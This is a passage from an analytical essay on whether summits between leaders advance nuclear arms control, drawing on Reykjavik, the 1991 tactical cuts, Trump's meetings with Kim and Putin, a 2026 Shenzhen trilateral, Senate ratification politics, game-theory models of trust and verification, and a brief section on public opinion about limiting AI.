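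The leaders' officials worked through the night between the two days. Paul Nitze, for the Americans, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, settled on ceilings of 6,000 strategic warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each country. The next morning the leaders agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to limit each country to 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. By the last session the leaders were improvising. The Americans proposed scrapping all ballistic missiles within ten years, and Gorbachev countered with all strategic weapons. Reagan then said he would be happy to get rid of every nuclear weapon, and Gorbachev said they could do it.

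But Gorbachev still wanted the word "laboratory" in the agreement, and Reagan refused. Since he had offered everything as a single package, they left Iceland with no agreement.

The 1986 Reykjavik summit looked like a failure, but later treaties included much of what the leaders had discussed there. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated the intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over missile defense. Some of his scientists had been arguing that the Soviet Union could overwhelm an American shield for much less than the shield would cost. Officials then spent most of a year on the details, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. The 1991 START I treaty kept the ceilings discussed at Reykjavik of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 strategic missiles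 and bombers. Druckman and Wallensteen conclude from the episode that summits are "not well-suited for negotiating details" but can occasionally turn a relationship around.

The meeting gave each leader a clear view of the other's limits. Gorbachev learned that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and would not give up his missile defense program. The Geneva delegations could not have learned either fact with the same certainty, because they had no authority to offer so much.

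That authority alarmed American officials and allies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had not studied scrapping all ballistic missiles, and their chairman, William Crowe, told Reagan two weeks later that it would be very risky. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, flew to Camp David in November to make sure Britain could still buy the American submarine missiles its deterrent would depend on. If Gorbachev had dropped the word "laboratory", Reagan would have gone home with a deal that his military and his closest ally opposed.

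### The parallel cuts of 1991

The largest nuclear reductions that leaders have personally initiated were made without a summit. On September 27, 1991, George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took the country's strategic bombers off alert. He had telephoned Gorbachev beforehand, but he did not make the cuts conditional on a Soviet reply. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin, who took over in Moscow when the Soviet Union dissolved, extended them in January 1992.

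Leaders' authority mattered more in the 1991 American and Soviet cuts to tactical nuclear weapons than at Reykjavik. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had earlier suggested giving up nuclear artillery, but civilian officials at the Pentagon had resisted. Once President George H. W. Bush asked for bold proposals, the military produced a plan in about three weeks. Neither government had to negotiate definitions or ask a legislature to ratify anything.

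Much of the motivation came from circumstances. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet republics were breaking away, and both governments worried about who would end up controlling the thousands of small warheads scattered across the republics. The American nuclear artillery shells in West Germany had also lost their purpose, because their range was so short that they would have exploded in or near newly united Germany.

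Because the process moved so quickly, neither side could inspect what the other had done, and American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all of its promises. Even so, both countries withdrew thousands of warheads in a few years, based only on two leaders' public statements.

### Trump with Kim and with Putin

Trump met Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, in Singapore on June 12, 2018. American presidents had always refused such a meeting, so Trump was using the freedom that the case for negotiating through leaders relies on. The two signed a statement of four short points, in which Kim promised to "work towards complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". They did not define the phrase, which North Korea takes to include an end to American nuclear protection of South Korea. At his press conference, Trump then suspended military exercises with South Korea,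 which surprised the South Korean government. He got no limit on North Korean weapons in exchange.

Officials tried to prepare for the second summit, held in Hanoi in February 2019. Stephen Biegun, the American envoy, held several rounds of talks with North Korean officials, but they had no authority to discuss the nuclear program because Kim reserved that subject for himself. In Hanoi, Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted most of the sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump wanted him to give up his weapons and undeclared sites as well, and walked out. The two met briefly on the border between the Koreas that June, and talks between officials in Stockholm collapsed within a day in October.

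The meetings between Trump and Kim had some value. North Korea tested no long-range missile between the end of 2017 and 2022, and the 2017 threats of war stopped. But Kim had announced the pause in testing before they met, and his arsenal kept growing. SIPRI estimated it at 10 to 20 warheads in 2018 and about 50 in 2025.

Trump met Putin in Anchorage on August 15, 2025 to discuss Ukraine, in a meeting the White House had arranged in about a week. Trump wanted a ceasefire, but he left without one after nearly three hours of talks and dropped the demand the next day. On the evening of the meeting, he told Fox News that they had negotiated over land swaps and security guarantees for Ukraine and had largely agreed. In early September, Putin told reporters in Beijing that territory and security guarantees "did not come up" at Anchorage, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin invites Zelensky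 for peace talks in Moscow during Beijing press conference* (2025).

Putin may have meant only that nobody proposed trading one for the other. Even so, this is poor evidence that meeting helps leaders understand each other. They had issued no agreed text, so their officials had nothing they could use to settle the question.

### Shenzhen, November 19, 2026

The three-way meeting in Shenzhen is the most recent test and the only one that included China. Putin and Trump discussed the idea in a phone call on September 8 (AFP, 2026), which left ten weeks to prepare.

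The leaders met for 80 minutes by most accounts, though CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy* gives 90. The subjects included nuclear weapons, Ukraine, the Middle East, Korea, freedom of navigation, the law of the sea, the International Criminal Court, reform of the United Nations and fuel supplies. Eighty minutes allows less than nine minutes for each, including the opening speeches and interpreting. Trump called the meeting "bigger than Yalta", the 1945 conference where the American, British and Soviet leaders spent more than a week planning the postwar order.

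The declaration addresses nuclear weapons in its fourth and last point, after UN reform, refined petroleum and the criminal court. That point contains only the 1985 sentence and the promise of a dialogue. The leaders agreed to no limit on any weapon, named no negotiators and left out verification. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would bind nobody.

The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) set a modest standard for success, which was a commitment by the leaders and clear directives to their experts to begin talks. The leaders made the commitment but did not give the directives. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and mechanisms to prevent crises and miscalculation, according to the Chinese account of the meeting, but the declaration set up none of them.

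On one reading, the Shenzhen meeting was still real progress. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* points out that in February the last treaty had just expired, the three leaders had never met as a group, and "there was no channel". Now there is a promise of one that includes China. In the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*, China specialist Bonnie Glaser thinks cuts remain unlikely but that the three governments could usefully discuss crisis communication, nuclear doctrine and their suspicions about each other's nuclear testing. Putin sounded pleased. According to Gândul's *Putin a afirmat că la Conferința de la Yalta din 1945*, a free discussion began once the press had left and the prepared speeches were over, and he wanted the format to continue.

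The summit can also be read as theater. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball calls it "made-for-television" and a missed opportunity. He argues that neither half of the nuclear point was new, since the three countries, with Britain and France, had repeated the 1985 sentence in January 2022 and added that their ultimate goal was a world without nuclear weapons. The same five have held formal nuclear talks since 2010, without tangible results. Critics also told Reuters that Trump does too little groundwork before his summits, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's personalised diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit* (2026). Trump's own remarks gave the critics some support. When Fox News asked what headline he wanted from the meeting, he said he had "already gotten the headline" and pointed to Xi's welcome at the airport,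 according to Lotz's *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026).

Kimball is right that a channel existed in February, because the five-power talks never formally ended. But the bilateral channels, where most bargaining takes place, had closed. Washington broke off its strategic dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. American and Chinese officials last met specifically on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A promise from all three leaders to resume talks has some value if officials act on it.

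So far the summit has not led to separate three-way talks on nuclear risks. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said afterward that the three countries would coordinate at working level. The next day Ryabkov said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with or without China, but allowed that the declaration might become a starting point. He added that Russia would not discuss nuclear risks separately from other issues that affect strategic stability, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. Moscow has long used the phrase "strategic stability" to bring in missile defense, the issue over which the Reykjavik summit failed, among other subjects. Late in November Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy aide, said the three foreign ministries would continue the work but that nobody had yet planned separate three-way consultations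 on nuclear risks, Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reported.

The obvious next occasion for the three leaders to meet is the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump is hosting at his Miami golf resort on December 14 and 15. Eurasia Review's writer proposed judging the skeptics right if the three governments do not use the summit to name negotiators and set a first date for talks. On December 4 Trump said he did not expect Putin to come, and no one has announced another meeting of the three, according to The Straits Times' *Russia's Putin not expected at G-20 summit in US, says Trump*. But two weeks is a short time in which to judge a summit, since Gorbachev took four and a half months after the Reykjavik summit to make the concession that rescued it.

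### Why some meetings led somewhere

Friendship between leaders explains little of why some nuclear negotiations succeed and others fail. Trump and Kim exchanged more than two dozen letters, and Trump told a rally that they "fell in love", but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. Reagan and Gorbachev liked each other but left Reykjavik frustrated and without a deal. Bush and Gorbachev announced reciprocal cuts to tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 without meeting to negotiate them.

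Reykjavik had only three weeks' notice, compared with ten for Shenzhen, but it had years of staff work behind it. The United States had first proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and Nitze and Akhromeyev could agree on ceilings overnight because their governments had been arguing about the same numbers for years. After Reykjavik, delegations in Geneva were ready to continue the leaders' work, but there was no delegation to do the same after Shenzhen. Global Policy's *The Helsinki Effect*, written after Trump and Putin met in Helsinki in 2018, likewise argues that the officials who test ideas before summits get too little of the credit.

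Staff work can't be the whole explanation, because Biegun's team did plenty of it before Hanoi. In both Reykjavik and the 1991 cuts, the two governments already wanted to get rid of the same weapons. Moscow wanted the American Pershing II missiles out of West Germany, from where they could hit Soviet territory within minutes, and Washington wanted to remove the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. At Hanoi, Kim wanted to keep his weapons and have the sanctions lifted. At Anchorage, Putin did not want to stop fighting on the terms available.

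These few cases do not clearly distinguish the two explanations, because governments that want an agreement also assign capable people to work on it. Most likely, leaders can speed up a deal, or rescue one that officials are stuck on, when both sides already want roughly the same thing. They are much less able to create that shared aim by talking.

On this account, the Shenzhen meeting could still produce steps to reduce the risk of accidents. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a three-way agreement to give notice of missile launches. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia, but the United States and China do not. Beijing has rejected calls to commit itself to a new agreement, but it voluntarily gave notice of its long-range missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also open a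 counterpart to the round-the-clock nuclear risk reduction centers in Washington and Moscow. On September 11, 2001, the American center used its line to assure the Kremlin that US forces were not on alert against Russia. A leader could order steps like these without giving up any warheads.

On cuts, by contrast, the obstacle at Shenzhen seems to have been Trump himself, not the officials. On the morning of the summit he told Fox News that he had asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, and that they had said they would and asked whether he would reduce his own by 2,000. Trump may have been paraphrasing loosely, and Chinese experts still say Beijing's position is that the United States and Russia must cut first. But if the offer was real, it was the sort of bargain that leaders are supposed to be able to strike. By SIPRI's count the United States has about 3,700 usable warheads,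 so it would have kept about 1,700, nearly three times China's entire stock. Trump said in the same interview that a country needs only about ten, but that cutting that far was "a hard thing to do for me".

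## Elections and approval at home

A president who wanted to cut the American arsenal as far as Trump described in Shenzhen would still need other people's consent. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with a foreign government and also bargains with whoever has to accept the result at home, such as a legislature, an army or a ruling party. Putnam called all the agreements that would win approval at home the leader's win-set. A deal survives only if it falls within both leaders' win-sets.

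Suppose Moscow will sign a treaty only if the United States gives up at least 300 warheads, and the Senate will approve a cut of up to 500. Both would accept any cut between 300 and 500. If the Senate's limit drops to 250, no deal is possible, however well the two presidents get on. If it drops only to 350, a deal is still possible, and the American negotiators can truthfully say that they cannot offer any more. A skeptical legislature can therefore win its own side better terms, as long as it would still approve a deal the other side accepts. This idea is called the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

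### What a president can agree to alone

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution* explains that the president leads negotiations in practice, though many people expected the Senate to share in them. The number of votes a treaty needs depends on attendance, so New START needed 65 when 97 senators voted.

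Under 22 U.S.C. § 2573, the government may not take action that would "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way unless the president makes a treaty, which needs the Senate's consent, or Congress passes a law authorizing the action. Richard Nixon took the second route in 1972 for the Interim Agreement, which put five-year limits on new missile launchers. Congress approved it by 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. The Justice Department has advised that Congress can even authorize a president to change the country's obligations under an existing arms treaty. But legislation must also pass the House, and most bills need 60 senators to end debate.

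The law still leaves a president some room because it covers only actions that "obligate" the country. It doesn't cover a promise with no legal force or a cut that a president orders. George H. W. Bush needed no vote for his 1991 withdrawals. That part of the law also doesn't define "militarily significant". Presidents now make executive agreements and non-binding arrangements more often than treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Trump could therefore announce a warhead cap with Putin and Xi, and keep to it, without Congress's approval, but the cap would not legally bind the United States and the next president could drop it.

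### Why a hawk may find it easier

Nixon, who had built his career on anti-communism, was applauded for visiting Beijing in 1972. Political scientists have argued ever since about whether hawks, leaders known for taking a hard line towards rivals, are better placed to make peace than doves, who are known for conciliation.

The usual argument is that voters know less than their leaders do about whether a rival can be trusted. If a dove proposes a deal, they can't tell whether the rival has become more reasonable or the dove just likes deals. A hawk would rather not make one, so a hawk's proposal is a sign that conditions have changed. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models two states that have two rounds to find out whether they can cooperate, neither knowing at first what the other wants. Diplomacy may also win a hawk votes. Schultz notes that a leader from a hawkish party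 who tries it moves towards the center, where the typical voter is, while a dove who tries it moves away.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, apply the argument to arms treaties. In their model, a politician's payoff is

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that goes to the military and f is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else. The fraction is the country's portion of whatever the two rivals are contesting, and g measures how much the politician cares about that contest. Hawks have a high g.

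Suppose both countries spend 10% of their resources on arms, and a treaty would cut both to 5%. Applying the formula to three American politicians, with values of g chosen for illustration, gives these payoffs:

| | No treaty | Both countries halve | Only the United States halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president (g = 0.225) | 1.013 | 1.063 | 1.025 |
| Senator with the deciding vote (g = 0.4) | 1.100 | 1.150 | 1.083 |
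| Hawkish president (g = 0.9) | 1.350 | 1.400 | 1.250 |

The senator, the hawkish president and the dovish president all prefer the treaty if the rival will comply. If the rival will cheat, the senator and the hawk would rather have no treaty, but the dove would still sign because he wants to spend less on arms anyway. The president knows whether the rival will comply, but the senator doesn't. The senator can therefore infer that the treaty is safe if a hawk signs it, but learns nothing if a dove does.

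In this example, a senator whose only evidence is a dovish president's signature should vote yes if the rival is at least 25% likely to comply. If the senator also gets a reward of 0.03 for defeating a president from the other party, that threshold rises to 70%. The same senator would still approve a hawk's treaty. In the model, polarization therefore hurts arms control, and it hurts doves most. Kreps and her colleagues add that nobody can tell from a vote whether a senator is hawkish or merely partisan.

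A dovish president can reassure the Senate about a treaty by winning the support of an endorser, a senator who specializes in defense, has seen the same intelligence as the president and is more hawkish than most colleagues. The endorser knows how much this support matters and demands a payment for it. In the model, the endorsement is still informative because the endorser would demand far more to support an unsafe treaty, and the other senators can see how much the president paid. Winning over the deciding senator directly would take a larger payment, one so large that a president with an unsafe treaty would not match it.

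In exchange for their votes, senators usually want more military spending on something the treaty doesn't cover, since a senator who set aside national security concerns for a local project such as a bridge would lose credibility. A dovish president's treaty therefore reduces military effort by less than its terms suggest. The model assumes that the rival doesn't react to this extra spending. That seems too simple, but Moscow apparently did not object to the increases that Carter and Obama offered.

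### What the Senate votes show

The votes fit the theory reasonably well. These are the main cases, from the list that Kreps and colleagues compiled:

| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 98% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | none, withdrawn in 1980 | |
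| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 91% |
| START I, 1991 | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 93–6 | 88% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 32% |

Republican presidents signed nine of the 15 agreements on the full list. Congress eventually approved all nine, though two limits on nuclear testing were not approved until 1990. Democratic presidents signed the other six, and the Senate approved four. With so few cases, the difference in success rates could be due to chance, so the bargaining behind the votes is better evidence.

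Nixon also made concessions for his agreements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, though Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said the administration was "determined to do" both anyway. Jimmy Carter promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and then canceled the B-1. After the 1978 elections, his staff counted 24 senators undecided on SALT II and estimated that they needed the votes of 20 of them.

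Carter's team first sought the support of Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, who compared the SALT II treaty to appeasement at Munich. They then tried Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, but he wanted to be president and came out against the treaty. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose judgment on defense other senators trusted. In return for his support, Nunn wanted the defense budget to grow by 4 to 5% after inflation, when Carter had requested 3%. Carter resisted through the autumn, then agreed to about 4% on December 12, 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter set the treaty aside.

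Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the ratification debate, thinks the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in the second half of August 1979. That can't be verified, but the Foreign Relations Committee did approve the treaty by 9 to 6 in November, so it still had a chance until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December.

Barack Obama needed at least nine Republican votes to get the New START treaty through the Senate. He focused on Jon Kyl of Arizona, whom other Republicans had largely left to bargain for them. Administration officials and Kyl had at least thirty exchanges over fifteen months. Obama promised $80 billion over a decade to modernize nuclear weapons and the factories that make them, and raised the offer to about $85 billion after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 midterms. Kyl still refused to support the treaty. Obama kept the offer in place, won the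 support of another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, and secured approval that December, before the new Senate convened.

George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a similar limit, 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads, and relied on an older treaty's inspections for verification. John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", but the Senate approved it without a single vote against. Republicans told Obama that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not be a tough negotiator, though Reagan had wanted the same thing and had nearly agreed to it at Reykjavik.

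Partisanship could also explain these votes. Democratic senators tend to support arms treaties whoever signs them, while Republicans mostly support their own party's. A Republican president would then start with nearly every senator's support, so his reputation isn't needed to explain the result. Russia also invaded Georgia in 2008, between the two treaties, which gave senators a new reason for doubt. The votes alone don't show which explanation matters more.

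### Testing the hawk's advantage on voters

Experiments can separate the effect of a leader's reputation as a hawk or dove from the effect of party. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) asked whether the public treats hawks and doves differently when they do exactly the same thing. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017 and described the results in a 2018 article before Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong Un.

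The respondents read about a fictional President Richards during a tense standoff with China in the Arctic in 2027. The researchers separately varied his party and whether he was a hawk or a dove. Respondents read that he either withdrew troops and canceled military exercises or changed nothing.

Conciliation raised disapproval of both presidents compared with doing nothing, by 12 percentage points for the hawk and 35 for the dove. The researchers then told people how China had responded. If China took advantage, both presidents lost approval, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded warmly, the hawk gained approval, but the dove was still worse off than if he had done nothing. People trusted the hawk's judgment more and also saw him as moderate.

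The 23-point gap is large, but the experiment is better evidence that hawks have an advantage than that voters dislike deals. Richards gave something up without getting a promise back, which is the kind of gesture people like least. A treaty requires something in return, and the 2023 survey by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that more than 80% of Americans favored arms talks with Russia and China.

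Being a hawk may also have disadvantages abroad. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that a hawk's friendly gesture may arouse more suspicion in the rival country, which could cancel out the hawk's advantage at home. Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that a rival may concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because it would rather the dove stay in office.

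Some rivals have instead seen an advantage in dealing with hawks. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred rightists because they could do what the left only talked about. In July 1986 Nixon, long out of office, urged Gorbachev to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for someone softer. Goldfien (2025) reports in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that Gorbachev needed little persuading and later called the American people's trust Reagan's most important asset.

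### Whether elections block deals or prompt them

Elections give leaders several reasons to avoid a deal, including the fear of looking weak. According to Friedman's *Issue Image Tradeoffs* (2022), hawkish positions win votes because people associate them with strong leadership, even after accounting for how much voters agree with the policy. Hawkishness makes candidates seem stronger, but not more decent or compassionate. A 2026 YouGov poll found a similar gap between policy and image. In that poll, 45% of Americans said force should be used rarely and 14% said frequently, but only 38% accepted the label "dove".

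A treaty's benefits, such as a cheaper arsenal or an avoided crisis, mostly arrive after the leader who signed it has left office, but critics can attack it from the day it is signed. Elections can also change what a leader must concede to win approval while the treaty is pending, as the 2010 midterms did for Obama. Senators with presidential ambitions, like Baker in 1979, have reason to withhold support.

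Leaders also like to have a success to show. Nixon wanted an overwhelming vote in 1972, when he was running for re-election, partly so that people would see him as a statesman. Approval of Reagan's Soviet policy surged once he began talking to Moscow in earnest. But any reward is usually brief. The rise in Obama's ratings after US forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 lasted a few weeks.

Voters rarely follow the details of a treaty. Shortly before the New START vote, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty, yet 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% had heard nothing. A leader can therefore get most of the electoral credit from the meeting itself, while agreeing to limits brings little credit and exposes him to attack. Elections probably lead to summits more reliably than to arms control.

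### Trump after the midterms

Trump went to Shenzhen sixteen days after the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, in which his party lost both houses of Congress. Analysts told Reuters that he was trying to bolster his standing. He can't run for president again, so his incentive was to strengthen his authority in Washington and his place in history.

Before the meeting, nine Democratic senators, led by Jeanne Shaheen of the Foreign Relations Committee, warned that American security "cannot be traded away for photo opportunities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Nine Democratic senators urge Trump to confront Xi, Putin at APEC*. They made demands about Ukraine, Taiwan and exports of advanced chips. Some Republicans in Congress defended the trip as an effort to avoid war, as Bennett (2026) reported in *Dems express 'points of anxiety' over Trump's summit with Putin and Xi*. Afterwards Chuck Schumer,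 the Senate Democratic leader, called the summit "a historic embarrassment" and accused Trump of bowing down to adversaries.

Republicans also attacked it, but over oil. The Ukrainian outlet Slovo i Dilo, relaying a Politico report, quotes Senator John Cornyn of Texas calling the fuel agreement a big mistake that would help Russia pay for its war. Cornyn also said it came too late to lower diesel prices before the midterms. Thom Tillis, who did not run again, hoped the Democratic majority would hold the administration to account. The White House replied that Trump wanted cheaper gasoline and still intended to end the war.

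None of these senators could vote on the declaration, because it is not binding. A treaty capping warheads would need a Senate vote, with support from both parties in the new Congress that meets in January 2027.

In theory, Trump should be well placed to win approval for an arms deal, because Democrats have nearly always voted for Republican presidents' arms treaties. In *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace*, written as he prepared to meet Kim in 2018, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz gave two reasons for doubt. They argued that a hawk has to be moderate enough to make concessions, and that many Democratic voters might reject a deal simply because it was Trump's.

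The hawk's advantage comes from seeming reluctant, but Trump has since spent two years saying how much he wants this deal and how well he gets on with Xi and Putin. To a suspicious senator, he now looks less like Nixon in 1972 than like the dove in the model, who would sign whether or not the other side meant to comply. If so, he would have to make concessions to win endorsements, as Carter and Obama did. To judge from the nine senators' joint statement, Democrats would ask for commitments on Ukraine and Taiwan, which Putin and Xi would dislike much more than another American submarine. Republican hawks would presumably ask for weapons.

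### Public opinion on limiting AI

Americans worry more about AI than most of them ever did about New START. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Those two findings are promising for a leader who wants to limit AI, but neither shows how people would react to a limit agreed with Xi. Many people might want AI to slow down and also want the United States to stay ahead of China. Reactive devaluation would also reduce support once people knew that Beijing liked the proposal. Senators had already clashed in September over Trump's dealings with Xi on AI and trade, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

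The law on arms limits might not stop a president from signing an AI agreement alone, because it covers armed forces and armaments, and a commercial AI model is not obviously either. But a promise about what private companies may build is worth little unless the president can make them obey, which would probably require Congress to pass a law.

### Putin and Xi

Neither Putin nor Xi has to win a competitive election. Goldfien argues that this reverses the hawk's advantage. Leaders who don't depend on voters don't need to convince them, and doves want a deal more than hawks do. On this argument, the best pairing is an elected hawk with an unelected dove. His examples are Reagan with Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin with Anwar Sadat. Gorbachev replaced his hardline foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and did not feel he had to explain his foreign policy to the public. Sadat kept pursuing a deal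 when his foreign ministers resigned in protest.

Powerful insiders can constrain an unelected leader too. Goldfien argues that generals and party chiefs know about as much as the leader does, so a hawkish reputation won't help to persuade them. That may be right, but they can still threaten the leader. Hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and Islamist soldiers killed Sadat in 1981, partly because they hated the peace with Israel. An elected leader who misjudges what his country will accept usually loses only his job. Goldfien also picked two successes with the same pairing, so his cases can't show how often that pairing fails or how often others work.

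Putin and Xi have worked to weaken the people who could stop them. Xi abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and in 2023 he replaced the commanders of the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based nuclear missiles. He would still need officers to carry out a cap that stopped their own forces from expanding, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much those officers could resist. Both men have also tied their authority to national strength, Putin over Ukraine and Xi over Taiwan, and would find it awkward to accept terms that looked like an American victory.

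For Goldfien, the greater difficulty is that neither Putin nor Xi is a dove. Putin invaded Ukraine, and Xi oversees the world's fastest-growing nuclear arsenal. They could get a deal approved far more easily than Trump, but they have less reason to want one.

Russia's parliament was once an obstacle to arms control, holding up START II for four years after the US Senate approved it in 1996. But in January 2021 both chambers approved a five-year extension of New START, and in February 2023 they approved Putin's decision to suspend Russia's participation in the treaty, each time in a single day.

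## Mistrust and the checking of promises

When Putin suspended Russia's part in New START in February 2023, his foreign ministry promised the same day that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits. The promise may have been sincere, but American inspectors could no longer go and count the weapons. A deal between leaders can work only if each side can believe the other, either because it can check or because the other side would not benefit from cheating.

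### What rivals doubt about each other

Mistrust covers several doubts that need different remedies. A government may suspect that its rival wants to dominate, though the rival claims to want only safety. It may suspect that the rival is hiding missiles. Or it may accept that the rival is honest today but doubt that it will keep its promise later. Political scientists call this last difficulty the commitment problem. James Fearon, whose 1995 article on the causes of war made the idea standard, pointed out that a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to demand more later. Its rival may then prefer to fight early, even though both would do better with a deal that lasted.

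Iraq shows that a government can be wrong about a rival's current conduct but right to doubt its aims and later behavior. In 2002 American officials believed that Saddam Hussein was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, although he had suspended the programs by 1996. But he planned to restart them once sanctions ended, as Coe and Vaynman note.

Meetings between leaders mostly help ease doubts about each other's aims, as Reykjavik eased Gorbachev's doubts about Reagan. But a leader who planned to cheat would try to sound just as sincere, as Hitler did to Chamberlain. Leaders can't verify warhead numbers by meeting, though they can order their officials to let inspectors in. Meetings help least with the commitment problem. Even if Xi sincerely promised Trump to stop at today's number of warheads, he or a successor could break that promise in ten years if China had become much stronger.

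### How much trust restraint needs

The earlier payoff tables for the arms race can be used to calculate how much a country must trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice. In the stag hunt, joint restraint is worth 3, building alone 2, joint building 1 and restraining alone 0. If p is the chance that the rival restrains, a country's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from building. Restraint is the better choice only if 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means p must be above 50%.

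In the prisoner's dilemma, building alone is worth 4. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, a country that builds can expect 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than it would get by restraining. Building is therefore the better choice even if the rival is certain to restrain. A warm summit that raises p from 40% to 60% changes the best choice in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

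Something has to alter the payoffs instead, and checking can do it. Suppose each side has a chance d of catching the other's cheating early enough to start building too, so that both end up with 1. Cheating on a rival that restrains then brings 4 − 3d on average, which falls below 3 once d passes one third. Beyond that point the game is a stag hunt, and the trust that restraint needs is (1 − d) / 2d:

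| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed before restraint pays |
|---|---|
| One third or less | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | About 6% |

Good inspections can therefore replace most of the trust, which is how governments that detest each other can sign arms treaties. But this works only if the government that catches a cheat responds, and skeptics of arms control think the United States usually doesn't.

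### Why rivals refuse to be inspected

Even when two rivals would both save money by not racing, they seldom agree to enough checking to make up for their lack of trust. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors see more than they came to see, and what they learn may help their own side in a war.

In their model, state A watches state B, which could arm. In each round, A either acts against B, through war, sanctions or its own arms buildup, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to let monitors in, accepts or refuses the offer, and then secretly decides whether to invest in arms. An investment costs k and works with probability λ. If it fails, A still notices the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B has let monitors in. The model has no false alarms.

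Without a deal, B arms because an armed B would get better offers. A then arms, attacks or puts up with it, and the two of them waste resources. In a deal, A gives B better terms for as long as it sees no cheating. B will keep its word only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, where G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and δ discounts the next round. On the left, S is the two sides' combined savings from the deal, which is the most A can take back from B if B cheats. B loses S if the weapons appear or if A detects the attempt.

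Suppose a dispute is worth 10, and an arms race would leave A with 5.5 and B with 4, so a deal saves 0.5. New weapons would raise B's 4 to 7. Each attempt to build them costs 0.2 and works one time in five, and a gain next round counts for 90% of a gain now. B's temptation to try is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.2, or 0.34. The deal holds only if 0.9 × 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) is at least 0.34, where τ is the share of attempts that A catches, so A must catch about 69%. If A's spies and satellites would catch only 40%, B must let inspectors in for the deal to hold.

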